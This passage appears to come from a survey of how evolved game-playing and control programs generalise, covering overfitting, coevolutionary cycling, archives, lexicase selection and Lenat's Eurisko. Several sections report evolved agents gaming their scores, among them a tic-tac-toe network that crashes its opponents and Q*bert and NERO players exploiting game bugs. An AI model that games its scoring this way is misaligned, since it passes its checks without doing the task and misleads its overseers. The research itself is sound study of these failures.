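Suppose an ant that checks only its right side for food is selected on a trail of ten pieces. The trail runs three squares east, four south and three west, so both corners are right turns, and the ant eats all ten pieces. On the mirror image of this trail, both corners are left turns. The ant eats the first three pieces, misses the turn and continues along the same row, wrapping around the grid until time runs out. It scores 1.0 on the selection trail and 0.3 on the held-out one, a gap of 0.7. An ant that checked both sides would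 have eaten no more on the first trail, so selection would not have favoured it.

Kuscu borrowed his remedy from machine learning, where researchers routinely separate training cases from test cases. The search scores each ant on a sample of different trails, and the researcher then judges the winner on trails outside the sample. In his doctoral thesis, Kuscu reports that sampling environments this way made it possible for learned behaviour to generalise. He also complains that genetic methods tend to memorise cases, like a look-up table, or compress them, when the aim should be to respond correctly to new cases.

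### Race drivers on unfamiliar tracks

The result in car racing was more encouraging, although the drivers also evolved on a single course. In *GP-RARS*, Shichel and Sipper evolved drivers for the Robot Auto Racing Simulator, an open-source game whose users held regular tournaments from 1995 to 2004. About 20 times per second of game time, a driver receives readings from the simulator and returns a speed and a wheel angle. Evolution produced one formula for the speed and another for the angle.

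The drivers belonged to a class that may not study the track before the race. For the other class, which may, researchers had already evolved ideal paths around known tracks. Shichel and Sipper point out that this approach works very well on those tracks and very badly on unknown ones.

The formulas could use nine direct readings, such as the car's speed, its sideways drift and the curvature of the current and next stretches of road. Handwritten code supplied two more inputs: the distance the car could travel on its present heading before leaving the road, and the angle of the road's edge at that point. Calculating these required loops and trigonometry, which the evolved formulas could not do.

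Shichel and Sipper selected drivers on a replica of the Sepang circuit in Malaysia, which they chose because it has sharp and moderate bends, U-turns and straights of different lengths. They made 20 runs of up to 255 generations, with a population of 250 drivers. In ten runs, they scored drivers by the distance they covered in 250 seconds. In the other ten, they compared lap times and ranked drivers that failed to finish by how far they got. The best driver, GP-Single-2, came from a lap-time run.

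On Sepang, GP-Single-2 averaged 159.8 seconds a lap, compared with 160.9 for Vector, the fastest of the twelve human-written drivers. Shichel and Sipper then raced all the drivers on 16 tracks from the August 2004 tournament, none of which they had used for selection. Vector came first with 229 points, GP-Single-2 second with 215, and the other evolved driver third with 186.

Finishing places can be compared across tracks, but lap times can't. GP-Single-2 came first of 14 on its selection track, and its average place on the held-out tracks was 3.9, a loss of about three places. It won four of the 16 races and came tenth or lower in two. Vector's average place was 3.7.

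One reason the driver travelled well is visible in its code. Worked out from the printed program, the speed formula comes to

*requested speed = A/V + A − 0.87 × D²*

where *A* is the clear road ahead, *V* the current speed and *D* the sideways drift, all on the framework's own scales. (Shichel and Sipper's simplified version reverses two of the signs.) More clear road raises the speed and drifting lowers it. *A*/*V* is the time until the car would leave the road, a quantity nobody had supplied and which evolution also used three times in the steering formula. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular track.

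Shichel and Sipper suspected that the variety in the Sepang track also mattered, so they repeated the evolution on v01, a fairly simple track, and tested the best resulting driver on other tracks. The table gives average lap times in seconds. The last column shows published times for drivers that other researchers had trained by machine learning.

| Track | Driver selected on v01 | GP-Single-2, selected on Sepang | Other learned driver |
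|---|---|---|---|
| v01 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| v03 | 90.0 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| clkwis | 71.7 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| Sepang | Broke down before finishing a lap | 159.8 | |

The v01 driver was 0.9 seconds faster than GP-Single-2 on v01 but took nearly twice as long on two unfamiliar tracks. Its times on those tracks also varied by 18 or 19 seconds from lap to lap. The simulator varies the road's grip at random, and the driver, though reliable on v01, evidently could not cope with the same variation elsewhere. The evidence is unusually clear because the track changed while the inputs and functions stayed the same.

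Two of the published times come from neural networks. Coulom trained one by trial and error on clkwis, and Ng and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a good human-written driver. GP-Single-2 beat the networks by between 2% and 17% on all four tracks with published network times, including two outside the table. The tracks were new to GP-Single-2, while most of the other learned drivers had trained on them. However, Ng and colleagues trained their networks for races in which a car has to last 60 laps.

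Shichel and Sipper's two drivers, including GP-Single-2, broke down after a few laps of long races because they picked up a little damage on each lap. Selection had used a single lap, where such damage carries no penalty. GP-Single-2 would not have lasted 60 laps, but it came first in three-lap races against other cars, with 242 points to the runner-up's 200, although it had no inputs about other cars. It apparently drove straight through the traffic, and three laps were presumably too few for the damage to stop it.

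The ant and the driver each evolved on a single course, so the number of courses can't explain why the ant was brittle and the driver wasn't. Their inputs probably explain much of the difference. The driver can see a bend before reaching it, and a sensible response to what it sees will work on most roads. An ant in a gap sees an empty square no matter where the trail resumes, so it can only evolve habits that suit the gaps it has met.

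Fitness also differed. The ant's world is exactly the same every time, which rewards memorising, whereas random grip makes it risky for a driver to rely on precise timing. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time across both tasks. The v01 runs isolate only the choice of track, and they show that good inputs alone are not enough.

### Fresh levels in a platform game

Kuscu's remedy was to select on varied cases, but each extra case takes computing time away from the search. *Evolutionary Behavior Tree Approaches for Navigating Platform Games* (Nicolau, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the extra cases were worth the time in a version of Super Mario Bros. that generates new levels from a random seed.

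Their players were behaviour trees, which here amount to lists of rules in order of priority. Each rule has one or two conditions and a series of actions. An invented example is "if there is an enemy ahead that Mario can stomp on, make a short jump to the right". The program carries out the first rule whose conditions hold, or a default rule at the end if none do. Crossover swaps whole rules between players.

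In half the experiments, the evolved rules controlled the player entirely. In the other half, a handwritten route planner was the default, so that the evolved rules could deal mainly with enemies and other immediate dangers. For each half, Nicolau and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the selection levels, in sets of ten. All five had the same total number of level sets to play, and each had 30 runs. They then tested the best players on 20 unseen sets.

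Nicolau and colleagues measured the held-out scores in the table. The selection scores are approximate, because they come from the end points of the straight lines that the team fitted to its learning curves.

| Levels used for selection | No planner: selection | Held-out | Gap | With planner: selection | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 38,400 | 21,700 | 16,700 | 54,500 | 34,200 | 20,300 |
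| Five fixed sets | 32,100 | 23,000 | 9,100 | 46,300 | 36,400 | 9,900 |
| One set, new every generation | 34,600 | 24,900 | 9,700 | 44,000 | 37,400 | 6,600 |
| Five sets, all new every generation | 30,100 | 25,400 | 4,700 | 41,700 | 39,300 | 2,400 |
| Five sets, one replaced every generation | 30,300 | 26,600 | 3,700 | 42,300 | 42,600 | −300 |

Players that trained on one fixed set of levels had the best selection scores and the worst held-out scores. Without the planner, they scored slightly lower on new levels than a handwritten routine that runs right and jumps over obstacles (21,790). With the planner, their held-out score fell a little as evolution went on.

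Replacing one set in each generation worked best, raising the held-out score by about a quarter over the single fixed set without any extra play. A player has to do well on each set for several consecutive generations, but no set stays long enough to be worth memorising. That may be why this method also beat replacing all five sets at once, which changes the standard completely each generation. The gaps for one changing set are less reliable than the others because its selection scores jumped by thousands of points depending on the difficulty of the latest levels.

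The planner made an even bigger difference. On unseen levels, the worst method with a planner beat the best method without one by a wide margin. The route planner was handwritten to work on any level, so every player that used it started with an ability that already generalised. The planner scored 31,174 on its own, and the best evolved rules added about 37% to that.

All the unseen levels came from the same generator and had the same range of difficulty. Within that limit, this is the most thorough of these tests because it measures the gap under several selection methods and compares the results with handwritten play.

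### Foragers that lost to a random walk

Using several maps doesn't fix a search whose score is uninformative. Guse and Vrajitoru, in *The Three-Headed Monster*, entered a 2008 contest to evolve an agent that looks for food on a map of 256 × 256 squares. The agent sees the height of the land in the 5 × 5 squares around it, but not the food. Grain grows mostly on high ground, and game animals live mostly on low ground. The agent's score is the amount of grain or game it has after 13,107 moves, whichever is smaller.

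Guse and Vrajitoru evolved two agents on one real map with 150 moves per test, and a third by evolving a condition and two responses in separate populations. They then ran each agent 1,000 times on each of ten maps, for the full 13,107 moves. The three agents averaged 0.8, 0.9 and 2.8, while an agent that moved at random averaged 30.7.

The new maps were probably not the main cause of this severe failure. At the random walk's average rate, an agent would collect only about a third of a piece of the scarcer food in 150 moves. Most programs must therefore have scored close to zero during selection, which left the search little basis for telling better programs from worse ones. The two simpler agents also ended up making the same move most of the time. This covers new ground over 150 moves, but over 13,107 moves the agent either repeats a loop of at most 256 squares or gets stuck at impassable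 terrain.

Guse and Vrajitoru's best evolved agent, which averaged 28.7, evolved on a small blank grid and was never exposed to a real map during evolution. It was selected only for avoiding squares it had already stepped on, and it did not use height or food. Because the agent had no access to its real position on the map, Guse and Vrajitoru started it from random coordinates. A handwritten loop kept it from standing still or moving into impassable squares. The agent eventually settled on one spot, and they suggested scrambling the coordinates from time to time to prevent this.

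Iba (1998), in *Evolutionary learning of communicating agents*, shows how a lack of communication can look like a failure to generalise. Four robots had to get past each other in a narrow aisle to reach their goals. Iba selected robots on 24 layouts and tested them on nine others, some of which he made by rotating or widening a passage. Robots that could send each other commands such as "stop" or "give way" solved all the selection layouts after about 60 generations on average. Robots that couldn't communicate had not solved them all after 100 generations.

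The communicating robots also did better on the test layouts, and Iba concludes that the silent ones had memorised particular situations. But the silent robots were already failing on the layouts used for selection, including one where only one robot reached its goal. Their worse results on the test layouts therefore reflect a framework that made cooperation difficult, as well as any tendency to memorise.

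### A runner with a different body

When an agent's body changes, the same command has different physical effects. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* tests this on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its controller receives 17 readings of position and speed and uses a separate evolved program to set the turning force at each of six joints.

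The researchers evolved controllers on the standard body, where the controllers scored 3,622, and then tested them on bodies with parts of different sizes. The controllers generalised so well that the researchers rejected body size as a benchmark, because they wanted tasks that a controller could not solve without learning each one separately. The result is more believable because the researchers were looking for failure. But this was a side check on one kind of runner, and they give no average loss that could serve as a generalisation gap.

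They then kept the body the same and added obstacles: a wall to climb, a low tunnel, a maze, a jump and a set of stairs with holes. They evolved controllers separately on each obstacle, with five runs for each, and tested the best controller from each run ten times on every obstacle. They also evolved a group without obstacles. The scores below are averages.

| Obstacle in the test | Evolved on this obstacle | Best group evolved on another obstacle | Evolved without obstacles |
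|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 736 | 75 | 57 |
| Tunnel | 1,280 | 84 | 51 |
| Maze | 662 | 131 | 98 |
| Jump | 468 | 80 | 50 |
| Stairs | 375 | 54 | 36 |

Controllers failed on unfamiliar obstacles, scoring between 4% and 20% of what the specialists did. They probably earned those points by reaching the obstacle and getting stuck, since the reward is for moving forward. The study's normalised scores are even lower, mostly between 0 and 0.1, because normalising sets the lowest result on each obstacle to roughly zero.

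The inputs made this failure almost inevitable. Besides the 17 readings, the controller received the distance to the obstacle and a number identifying its type, but nothing about its shape. A controller that evolved on the wall had only ever received the wall's number, so it could not have evolved to respond to the tunnel's number by crouching, as a tunnel requires. By contrast, changing the size of a leg alters how far the runner moves with each stride, which immediately affects the position and speed readings.

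Including all five obstacles in selection helped. The best single graph reached 74% to 95% of the specialists' level on the wall, tunnel and stairs, but only 32% on the maze and 16% on the jump. It chose its behaviour mainly by doing arithmetic on the obstacle's number. A sixth obstacle would have a new number, and there is no reason to expect the same arithmetic to produce a suitable behaviour.

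The researchers also trained neural networks on the obstacles with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The networks quickly learned to get through the tunnel but never learned to climb the wall, which the evolved controllers could do. The researchers did not test the networks on altered bodies or unfamiliar obstacles, so the comparison shows how well each method learns but not which copes better with such changes.

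### Randomly repeated actions on the Atari

Without added randomness, the Atari 2600 emulator produces exactly the same game whenever it receives the same sequence of joystick moves. High scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a player can score well by replaying a fixed sequence without using the screen. The ant task has the same problem, since its trail never changes.

In 2018, Machado and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in which the emulator has a 25% chance, on each frame, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the player's new choice. A change of action takes effect on the intended frame 75% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. A memorised sequence that needs 20 changes on exactly the right frames works with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

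The rule disrupts sequences much less when their timing has some slack. If each change can be up to two frames late without harm, a given change succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98.4%, and all 20 changes succeed about 73% of the time.

The evolved Atari players described earlier already played under this kind of rule, so precisely timed, memorised moves can't explain their high scores, though crude habits such as the crouching punch explain some of them. The repeats were present during selection as well as in the final tests, so the scores don't show how the players would respond if the randomness changed. Testing that would require evolving a player without the repeats and then switching them on. DeepMind's 2015 scores for DQN predate the proposal, so comparing them with the evolved players' scores doesn't settle whether evolved programs or neural networks cope better with this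 randomness.

### Which shifts have good evidence

The best evidence by far is for new courses of a familiar kind. The racing and platform-game studies both tested evolved programs on at least 16 unseen tracks or level sets and compared them with handwritten programs. Both studies also varied the cases used to select programs, while keeping the inputs and functions the same, and found that this choice could determine whether a program generalised.

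There is little evidence on longer contests or altered bodies. The race drivers and the foragers both did badly in longer contests, and for altered bodies there is one side check, with a favourable result. There is almost no evidence on how an old program fares under new rules, apart from Eurisko's 1981 fleet, many of whose best designs became illegal or useless a year later.

None of these studies tested evolved programs and neural networks on the same change. The racing comparison comes closest, but it tested the evolved drivers on new tracks and the networks mostly on familiar ones. It shows that evolved programs can compete after a change of track, but not whether the same change would have reduced the networks' performance more or less.

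| Study | Shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kuscu, artificial ant | Other food trails | Brittle after selection on one trail; sampling many trails helped |
| Shichel and Sipper, selected on Sepang | 16 new tracks | From 1st place to an average of 3.9th among 14 drivers |
| Shichel and Sipper, selected on v01 | Three new tracks | Nearly twice GP-Single-2's lap time on two, broke down on the third |
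| Shichel and Sipper, selected on Sepang | Races of many laps | Broke down every time |
| Nicolau and colleagues, one fixed set | New levels | Lost about 37% of the selection score with a planner, 43% without |
| Nicolau and colleagues, one of five sets replaced every generation | New levels | Lost nothing with a planner, about 12% without |
| Guse and Vrajitoru | New maps and 87 times as many moves | 0.8 to 2.8, against 30.7 for a random walk |
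| Iba | Nine new layouts | Communicating robots did better, but silent ones were already failing in selection |
| *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs* | Altered body size | Generalised; no average loss given |
| *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs* | Unfamiliar obstacle | 4% to 20% of the specialists' score |
| Atari players | Randomly repeated actions | High scores in some games, but the repeats were also present in selection |

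## How selection on narrow tests produces specialists

The ant that evolved on a single trail and the race driver that evolved on v01 did well on their own courses and badly on others. Selection explains much of this, because it favours any program that scores higher on the tests in use, however it does so.

A program's mean score on its selection cases is the sum of *g*, the points from skills that also work elsewhere, and *q*, the points from peculiarities of those cases. Selection acts on this sum, but only *g* remains on held-out cases of equal difficulty, so the generalisation gap is *q*. If a mutation adds 8 points to *q* and takes 5 from *g*, the mutant beats its parent by 3 points in selection and tends to replace it, although it scores 5 points lower on held-out cases. Such mutations would explain how some of the platform-game players got slightly worse on new levels while their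 selection scores kept rising.

Selection on a narrow test can favour programs that exploit a peculiarity of that test, such as the layout of a track, a fault in the game's software or a weakness that the current opponents happen to share.

### Winning through a fault

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved systems that surprised the people running them. In one, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries were ordinary search programs, but one was an evolved neural network. It calculated the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so it could choose squares enormously far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their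 stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

If the other students had stored only the occupied squares, the network would have had no wins from crashes. Its opening move would also have become a handicap, because a piece millions of squares away can't help build a line, so the opponent effectively gets a free move. How much ordinary skill the network had besides this trick is unknown.

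The best-documented case is the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved the 1.7 million weights of a neural network to play it. In each iteration, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the weights of each, let each copy play one game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

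After the equivalent of one hour's training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, one run had produced a network that finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not advance to the second level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

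The network could not trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games, each starting with a random number of idle moves (up to 30), and 22 ended with a low score. The mean was 263,242 and the standard deviation 433,050. If the eight successful games all scored about the same, each would have earned roughly 970,000 points and the others only a few thousand each. With the bug repaired, the network would probably average a few thousand points, a loss of over 95%. The networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so the record holder might well have been a worse player than at least one of them.

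Another Q\*bert network collected a few points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the network lost a life with each jump but earned a new one from the points for the enemy. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead describe a known bug that kept the game from counting the lost life. If the network had lost a life with each jump and not earned it back, it would have run out of lives after a few jumps, with only its early points and those from a handful of kills.

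When evolution exploits a bug, fixing the bug and evolving again can work well. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach evolving robots to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game engine to climb straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to go around. The framework had always allowed this solution, and evolution found it once the easier one was gone.

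These faults resemble the gaps in the Traveller rulebook that Eurisko's fleets exploited, except that those fleets were legal under the published rules. Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows that such exploits occur in many kinds of evolved system, but not how often they occur.

### Cycling and forgetting

Tests can stay narrow even under coevolution, where the opponents keep changing, because the opponents can all share the same weakness. Koza's boxers, for example, throw only left punches.

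Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied specialisation with "number games", in which each player is just a number or a short list of numbers. Higher numbers are better, so it is easy to see whether players are really improving. In one game, each player has two numbers. A contest compares two players only on the number where they are closer, and the higher number wins.

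Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example of three players that beat each other in a circle. With 2 added to every number to avoid negative values, the players are A = (2, 2), B = (1, 4) and C = (4, 3). When A meets B, their first numbers differ by 1 and their second numbers by 2, so the first numbers decide the game and A wins. The table shows each player's result against the others, counting a game between identical players as half a win.

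| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of its two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | ½ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B (1, 4) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 5 |
| C (4, 3) | 1 | 0 | ½ | 7 |

Suppose 80% of a population are copies of C, the player with the highest total score, and A and B make up 10% each. The average scores are 0.5 for C, 0.85 for B and 0.15 for A, so B spreads. Once B makes up 80% and the other two 10% each, A scores 0.85 and spreads in turn, although A has not changed. When A is common, C takes over again.

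Each new champion beats the one before it, so a researcher who checks only that will see steady improvement, even though the champion's total goes from 7 to 5 to 4 and back to 7. The population also loses abilities it had, since B could beat C, but A, which replaced B, loses to C.

Watson and Pollack say that such a population "chases its own tail", and distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which describes a population of competing language-model agents, also warns that relative fitness "cannot by itself certify progress".

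Noble's lecture notes, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, summarise Watson and Pollack's experiments. The simplest used two populations of 25 players, and each player had a single number from 0 to 100. When each player met 15 opponents from the other population, both populations reached the maximum. When each met only one, the populations periodically "disengaged". This happens when one side gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. The losers then all have the same score, so selection can't favour the better ones. The early Robocode tanks that scored nothing against handwritten opponents had the same problem.

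In another game, each player had ten numbers, and the winner was the player with the higher number in the position where the two differed most. In a three-number version, (9, 2, 2) beats (5, 5, 5) because the biggest difference is between 9 and 5, even though its total is lower, at 13 against 15. The populations became specialists that concentrated on a few numbers at a time, and no true generalist evolved. When the smallest difference decided the winner instead, as in the example with A, B and C, selection could push the players' real quality down.

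Circular results don't always prevent progress, however. Funes and Pujals analysed a simple method in which a single player repeatedly produces a mutant, which replaces it if it wins. In the two-number game, this player improves at a constant average rate. For random steps of up to one unit in any direction, half of the winning mutants have a lower total than the player they beat. These mutants lose 0.35 on average, but the other half gain 0.85, so the total rises by about 0.25 with each win. Funes and Pujals also prove that if the winning steps balance out exactly, the player wanders at random. In games where the winning steps go in the wrong direction on average, later players become almost certain to lose to early ones.

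Watson and Pollack's result was less favourable, possibly because the numbers in their populations had an upper limit. Funes and Pujals show that even their simple method never settles on the best player in a bounded version of the game.

The number games are relevant to real ones partly because a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles them, as Bucci and Pollack show in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*. However, Benford and Lehre (2025), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, prove that a coevolutionary algorithm will very probably find optimal play in Nim and other games in which both players have the same moves available. For many of these games, their upper limit on the time required grows fairly modestly with the number of positions. Whether coevolution works therefore depends on the game as well as the algorithm.

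### More cases, changing cases and noise

The most direct remedy is to test each program on more cases. Watson and Pollack's populations needed 15 opponents per player rather than one, which raises the number of contests per generation from 25 to 375 for a population of 25. Changing the cases can take less computation than adding more. In the platform-game experiments, it raised held-out scores by up to about a quarter without any extra play.

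Varying the test cases helps only if it removes the patterns that programs can exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible every generation, so no network could inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Randomising the order solved the problem and took almost no effort once someone had noticed the pattern.

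Noise works in a similar way, by varying conditions that would otherwise stay constant. Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuit, another case in the collection, worked only at the temperature of the laboratory where it had evolved. If the temperature had varied during selection, circuits that depended on a particular temperature would have scored worse.

The Q\*bert result shows the limits of this remedy. Training and test games both started with up to 30 random idle moves, yet Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that many of their networks were not robust to the different starts. Their best Breakout network sometimes dug a hole through the wall and scored highly, but from other starts it soon lost, and its scores averaged 105.7 with a standard deviation of 158. Each copy played only one game per iteration, so a fragile network with a lucky start could easily be among the best 50.

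Playing more games per copy would have reduced the effect of luck, but the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. Even perfect averages would have favoured the Q\*bert exploit, which worked in about 27% of games but still averaged nearly 16 times the score of the next-best run. Noise eliminates an exploit only if its failures lose more points than its successes gain. Fixing the bug would have been more effective here, as would capping the reward for any single event, which reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes do. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not cap rewards, and they observed that their players pursued the biggest ones, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective.

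### An archive of past opponents

Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", from the 1990s, is a remedy for forgetting. It stores the best player of each generation and tests new players against a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents.

Suppose, for example, that the population consists entirely of C, and two mutants appear, B = (1, 4) and a much better player, D = (5, 5). Both beat C, so selection on current opponents can't distinguish them. Against an archive containing A, B and C, D wins all three games, while B gets one win, one draw and one loss, so selection now clearly favours D. A, B and C all get the same score against this archive. Using it can stop selection from cycling through the same players, but a better player can still appear only if a mutation produces one.

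*Digital Red Queen* (2026) measured the effect in Core War, a contest between computer programs. Lengthening the history of past opponents from one to ten reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77%, but a count of cycles is weak evidence of how the programs would perform against outside opponents.

Testing a player against ten archived opponents takes ten times as many one-to-one games as testing it against one. Using more opponents also has a theoretical limit. Funes and Pujals studied a version of their method in which each new player must beat all of the last *N* players. They prove that, in games with three winning and losing sectors, this version wanders at random if the simple method does. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) adds that an archived elite can influence the search over many generations, in ways that a measure of current fitness may not capture. It also describes circular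 dominance as hard to eliminate completely, especially in games with more than three strategies.

### Selection case by case

A player's average score can hide a rare skill. Suppose three players evolved for a game with three maps score as follows out of 10.

| Player | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Average | Chance of becoming a parent under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | 1/3 |
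| Q | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6.0 | 1/3 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 1/3 |

If selection uses the average, R loses any comparison with P or Q and will probably disappear, along with the only real competence on map 3. Lexicase selection avoids averages altogether. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) sets out the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Put every player in a pool and shuffle the test cases.
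2. Keep only the players with the best result on the first case.
3. Apply the next case to those that remain, and continue until one player is left.
4. If the cases run out first, choose at random among the remaining players.

The computer reshuffles the cases before choosing each parent. The example has no ties, so the first map always determines the choice and each player has the same chance of being chosen.

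According to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), lexicase has outperformed tournament selection, which compares overall scores, on two standard collections of programming problems, and seems to keep populations more diverse. These problems require programs for well-defined tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about games. The advantage is also open to dispute, and *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) is a critical reflection on lexicase.

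Lexicase can also miss a good generalist. A fourth player that scored 7 on every map would have the highest average by a full point, but lexicase would never select it, because it wouldn't be the best on any map. Lexicase keeps specialists because crossover or mutation may combine their skills, so a researcher should still choose the final player by its overall score. In games with dice, the player with the best result on the first case may simply have been the luckiest.

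Choosing one parent from 500 players with 100 cases can take up to 50,000 comparisons. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes this as a minor problem in practice, because running the programs usually takes longer than selecting among them. *Batch Tournament Selection for Genetic Programming* (2019) treats the computing time as a more serious problem and proposes a compromise that groups the cases into batches and holds an ordinary tournament on each batch.

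Noble and Watson (2001), in *Pareto coevolution*, applied a related idea to games by treating each opponent as a separate measure of success. A player is eliminated only if some other player does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The all-round player with three scores of 7 would survive this test, and so would P, Q and R. Noble reports that this method outperformed standard coevolution in Texas Hold'em poker. One of the resulting players never bluffed, and before the shared cards appeared it bet as much as possible with an ace or a pair and folded everything else. The method needs each player's result against each opponent, but a table of all possible strategies would be far too large, so Noble and Watson's algorithm used only the opponents present in each generation, which gives a noisy and partial picture.

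### Which of these failures belong to evolution

Neural networks trained by other methods also overfit, so evolution does not explain all of this. The split between *g* and *q* applies to any method that raises a score on a limited set of tests. The tic-tac-toe and Q\*bert players were neural networks, and their exploits did not require evolution. A network trained by reinforcement learning could also have learned to use the Q\*bert bug if it had encountered it.

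Cycling can also arise outside evolution, whenever opponents adapt to each other. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attackers and defenders compete in a reinforcement-learning system, and the defenders' survival time rises and falls as each side finds answers to the other. When one side stopped adapting, the other's strategies soon stopped developing. The paper argues that this cycling is useful because the threat of old attacks forces the defenders to keep a broad repertoire. That may be right, but survival times would also rise and fall if the defenders kept forgetting and relearning. Testing late defenders against stored early attackers would distinguish the two explanations.

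An evolving population loses a skill when the last program that has it is deleted, while a neural network loses one when further training overwrites the weights it depends on. Lexicase selection helps prevent the first kind of loss by protecting specialist programs, but it doesn't help a single network, which has only one set of weights. An archive of old opponents can help with both.

Evolution seems more prone than reinforcement learning to settle on crude strategies because, as Wilson and colleagues pointed out, selection usually depends only on each game's total score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs produced a player that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This strategy scored much better than random play, and the search rarely improved on it. The researchers contrast such behaviour with that of networks trained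 by reinforcement learning, but they relied on watching the games rather than on a controlled comparison.

Evolution is also especially likely to select lucky players, because it picks winners from noisy results in every generation. Luck inflated the scores of the backgammon players trained against Pubeval. A researcher who trains several networks and publishes the best will also tend to overrate the winner, but that selection happens only once.

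## Why edits stop producing useful programs in a new domain

Selection can only choose among the programs that variation produces, so even a perfect set of test cases doesn't help if nearly every edit produces nonsense. Lenat calls the share of useful results the "hit rate". He came to believe it explained why his earlier program AM had done well in mathematics and why Eurisko took years to get working.

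### Short definitions in AM

AM (1976) began with concepts about sets and 243 heuristics for exploring them. It produced definitions of numbers, arithmetic operations and primes, as well as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a test written in Lisp. In English, the test for the concept SetOfSets was "*s* is a set, and every element of *s* is a set." To generalise this, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout. The edited test picks out lists of lists, in which the elements have an order and can repeat. AM made this edit without evidence that the result would be meaningful. It treated the new test as the definition of a new concept, and might later search for examples of it.

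The definition requires both *s* and its elements to be sets. Changing only one of these requirements would also have produced a meaningful concept, either a list of sets or a set of lists. Lenat attributes this to Lisp's deep ties to mathematics. Useful mathematical concepts tend to have short Lisp definitions, and a small change to one definition often produces another useful concept. In his view, AM was searching among small Lisp tests, and its success was something of a fluke.

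AM built new definitions out of old ones, and the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same edits then stopped producing much of value.

### From 60 lines to three

Lenat at first blamed AM's decline on its inability to invent new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to let heuristics modify each other, as they had modified mathematical concepts, but the results were repeatedly terrible.

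Each heuristic then consisted of an If part and a Then part, and many of these parts were more than a page of Lisp. Lenat broke them up. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it, leaving out the details they all shared. After many such changes, no general If or Then part remained, and the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old edits began to produce a high percentage of useful heuristics again.

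The slots also showed what each piece of code was for. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, always created units in a standard format, taking about ten seconds per unit. Eurisko could use this information when editing the code, which it could not have done if the same commands were buried in a page of unlabelled code. New domains needed new slots, and Eurisko added about one for every seven heuristics it found.

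Lenat's evidence is a before-and-after comparison with no percentages for either period. He also changed the heuristics and the control system during the six years of work, so the shorter code may not account for all of the improvement.

Short code did not guarantee useful edits either. For example, a Eurisko heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. H12's quick test of whether it might apply joined several conditions with AND. Eurisko changed the AND to OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough.

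Suppose that H12 faces 100 tasks. Its original quick test lets through 10, and a slower, more careful test then accepts 4 of them. With OR, the quick test lets through 60, but the slower test still accepts only the same 4, so the edited heuristic runs the slower test 50 more times for no benefit. These numbers are invented, but Lenat reports that the new version was judged potentially relevant much more often and was truly relevant no more often than before.

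Eurisko deleted the failed version and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. One forbade replacing AND with OR in an If slot, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Since most of these rules were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule against replacing AND with OR survived, along with a variant of a rule against generalising the quick test.

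### Results in other domains

Lenat tried the same approach in several domains, with very uneven results.

| Domain | Main finds | New heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller fleets | Two winning fleets | Many, including the "nearly extreme" rule |
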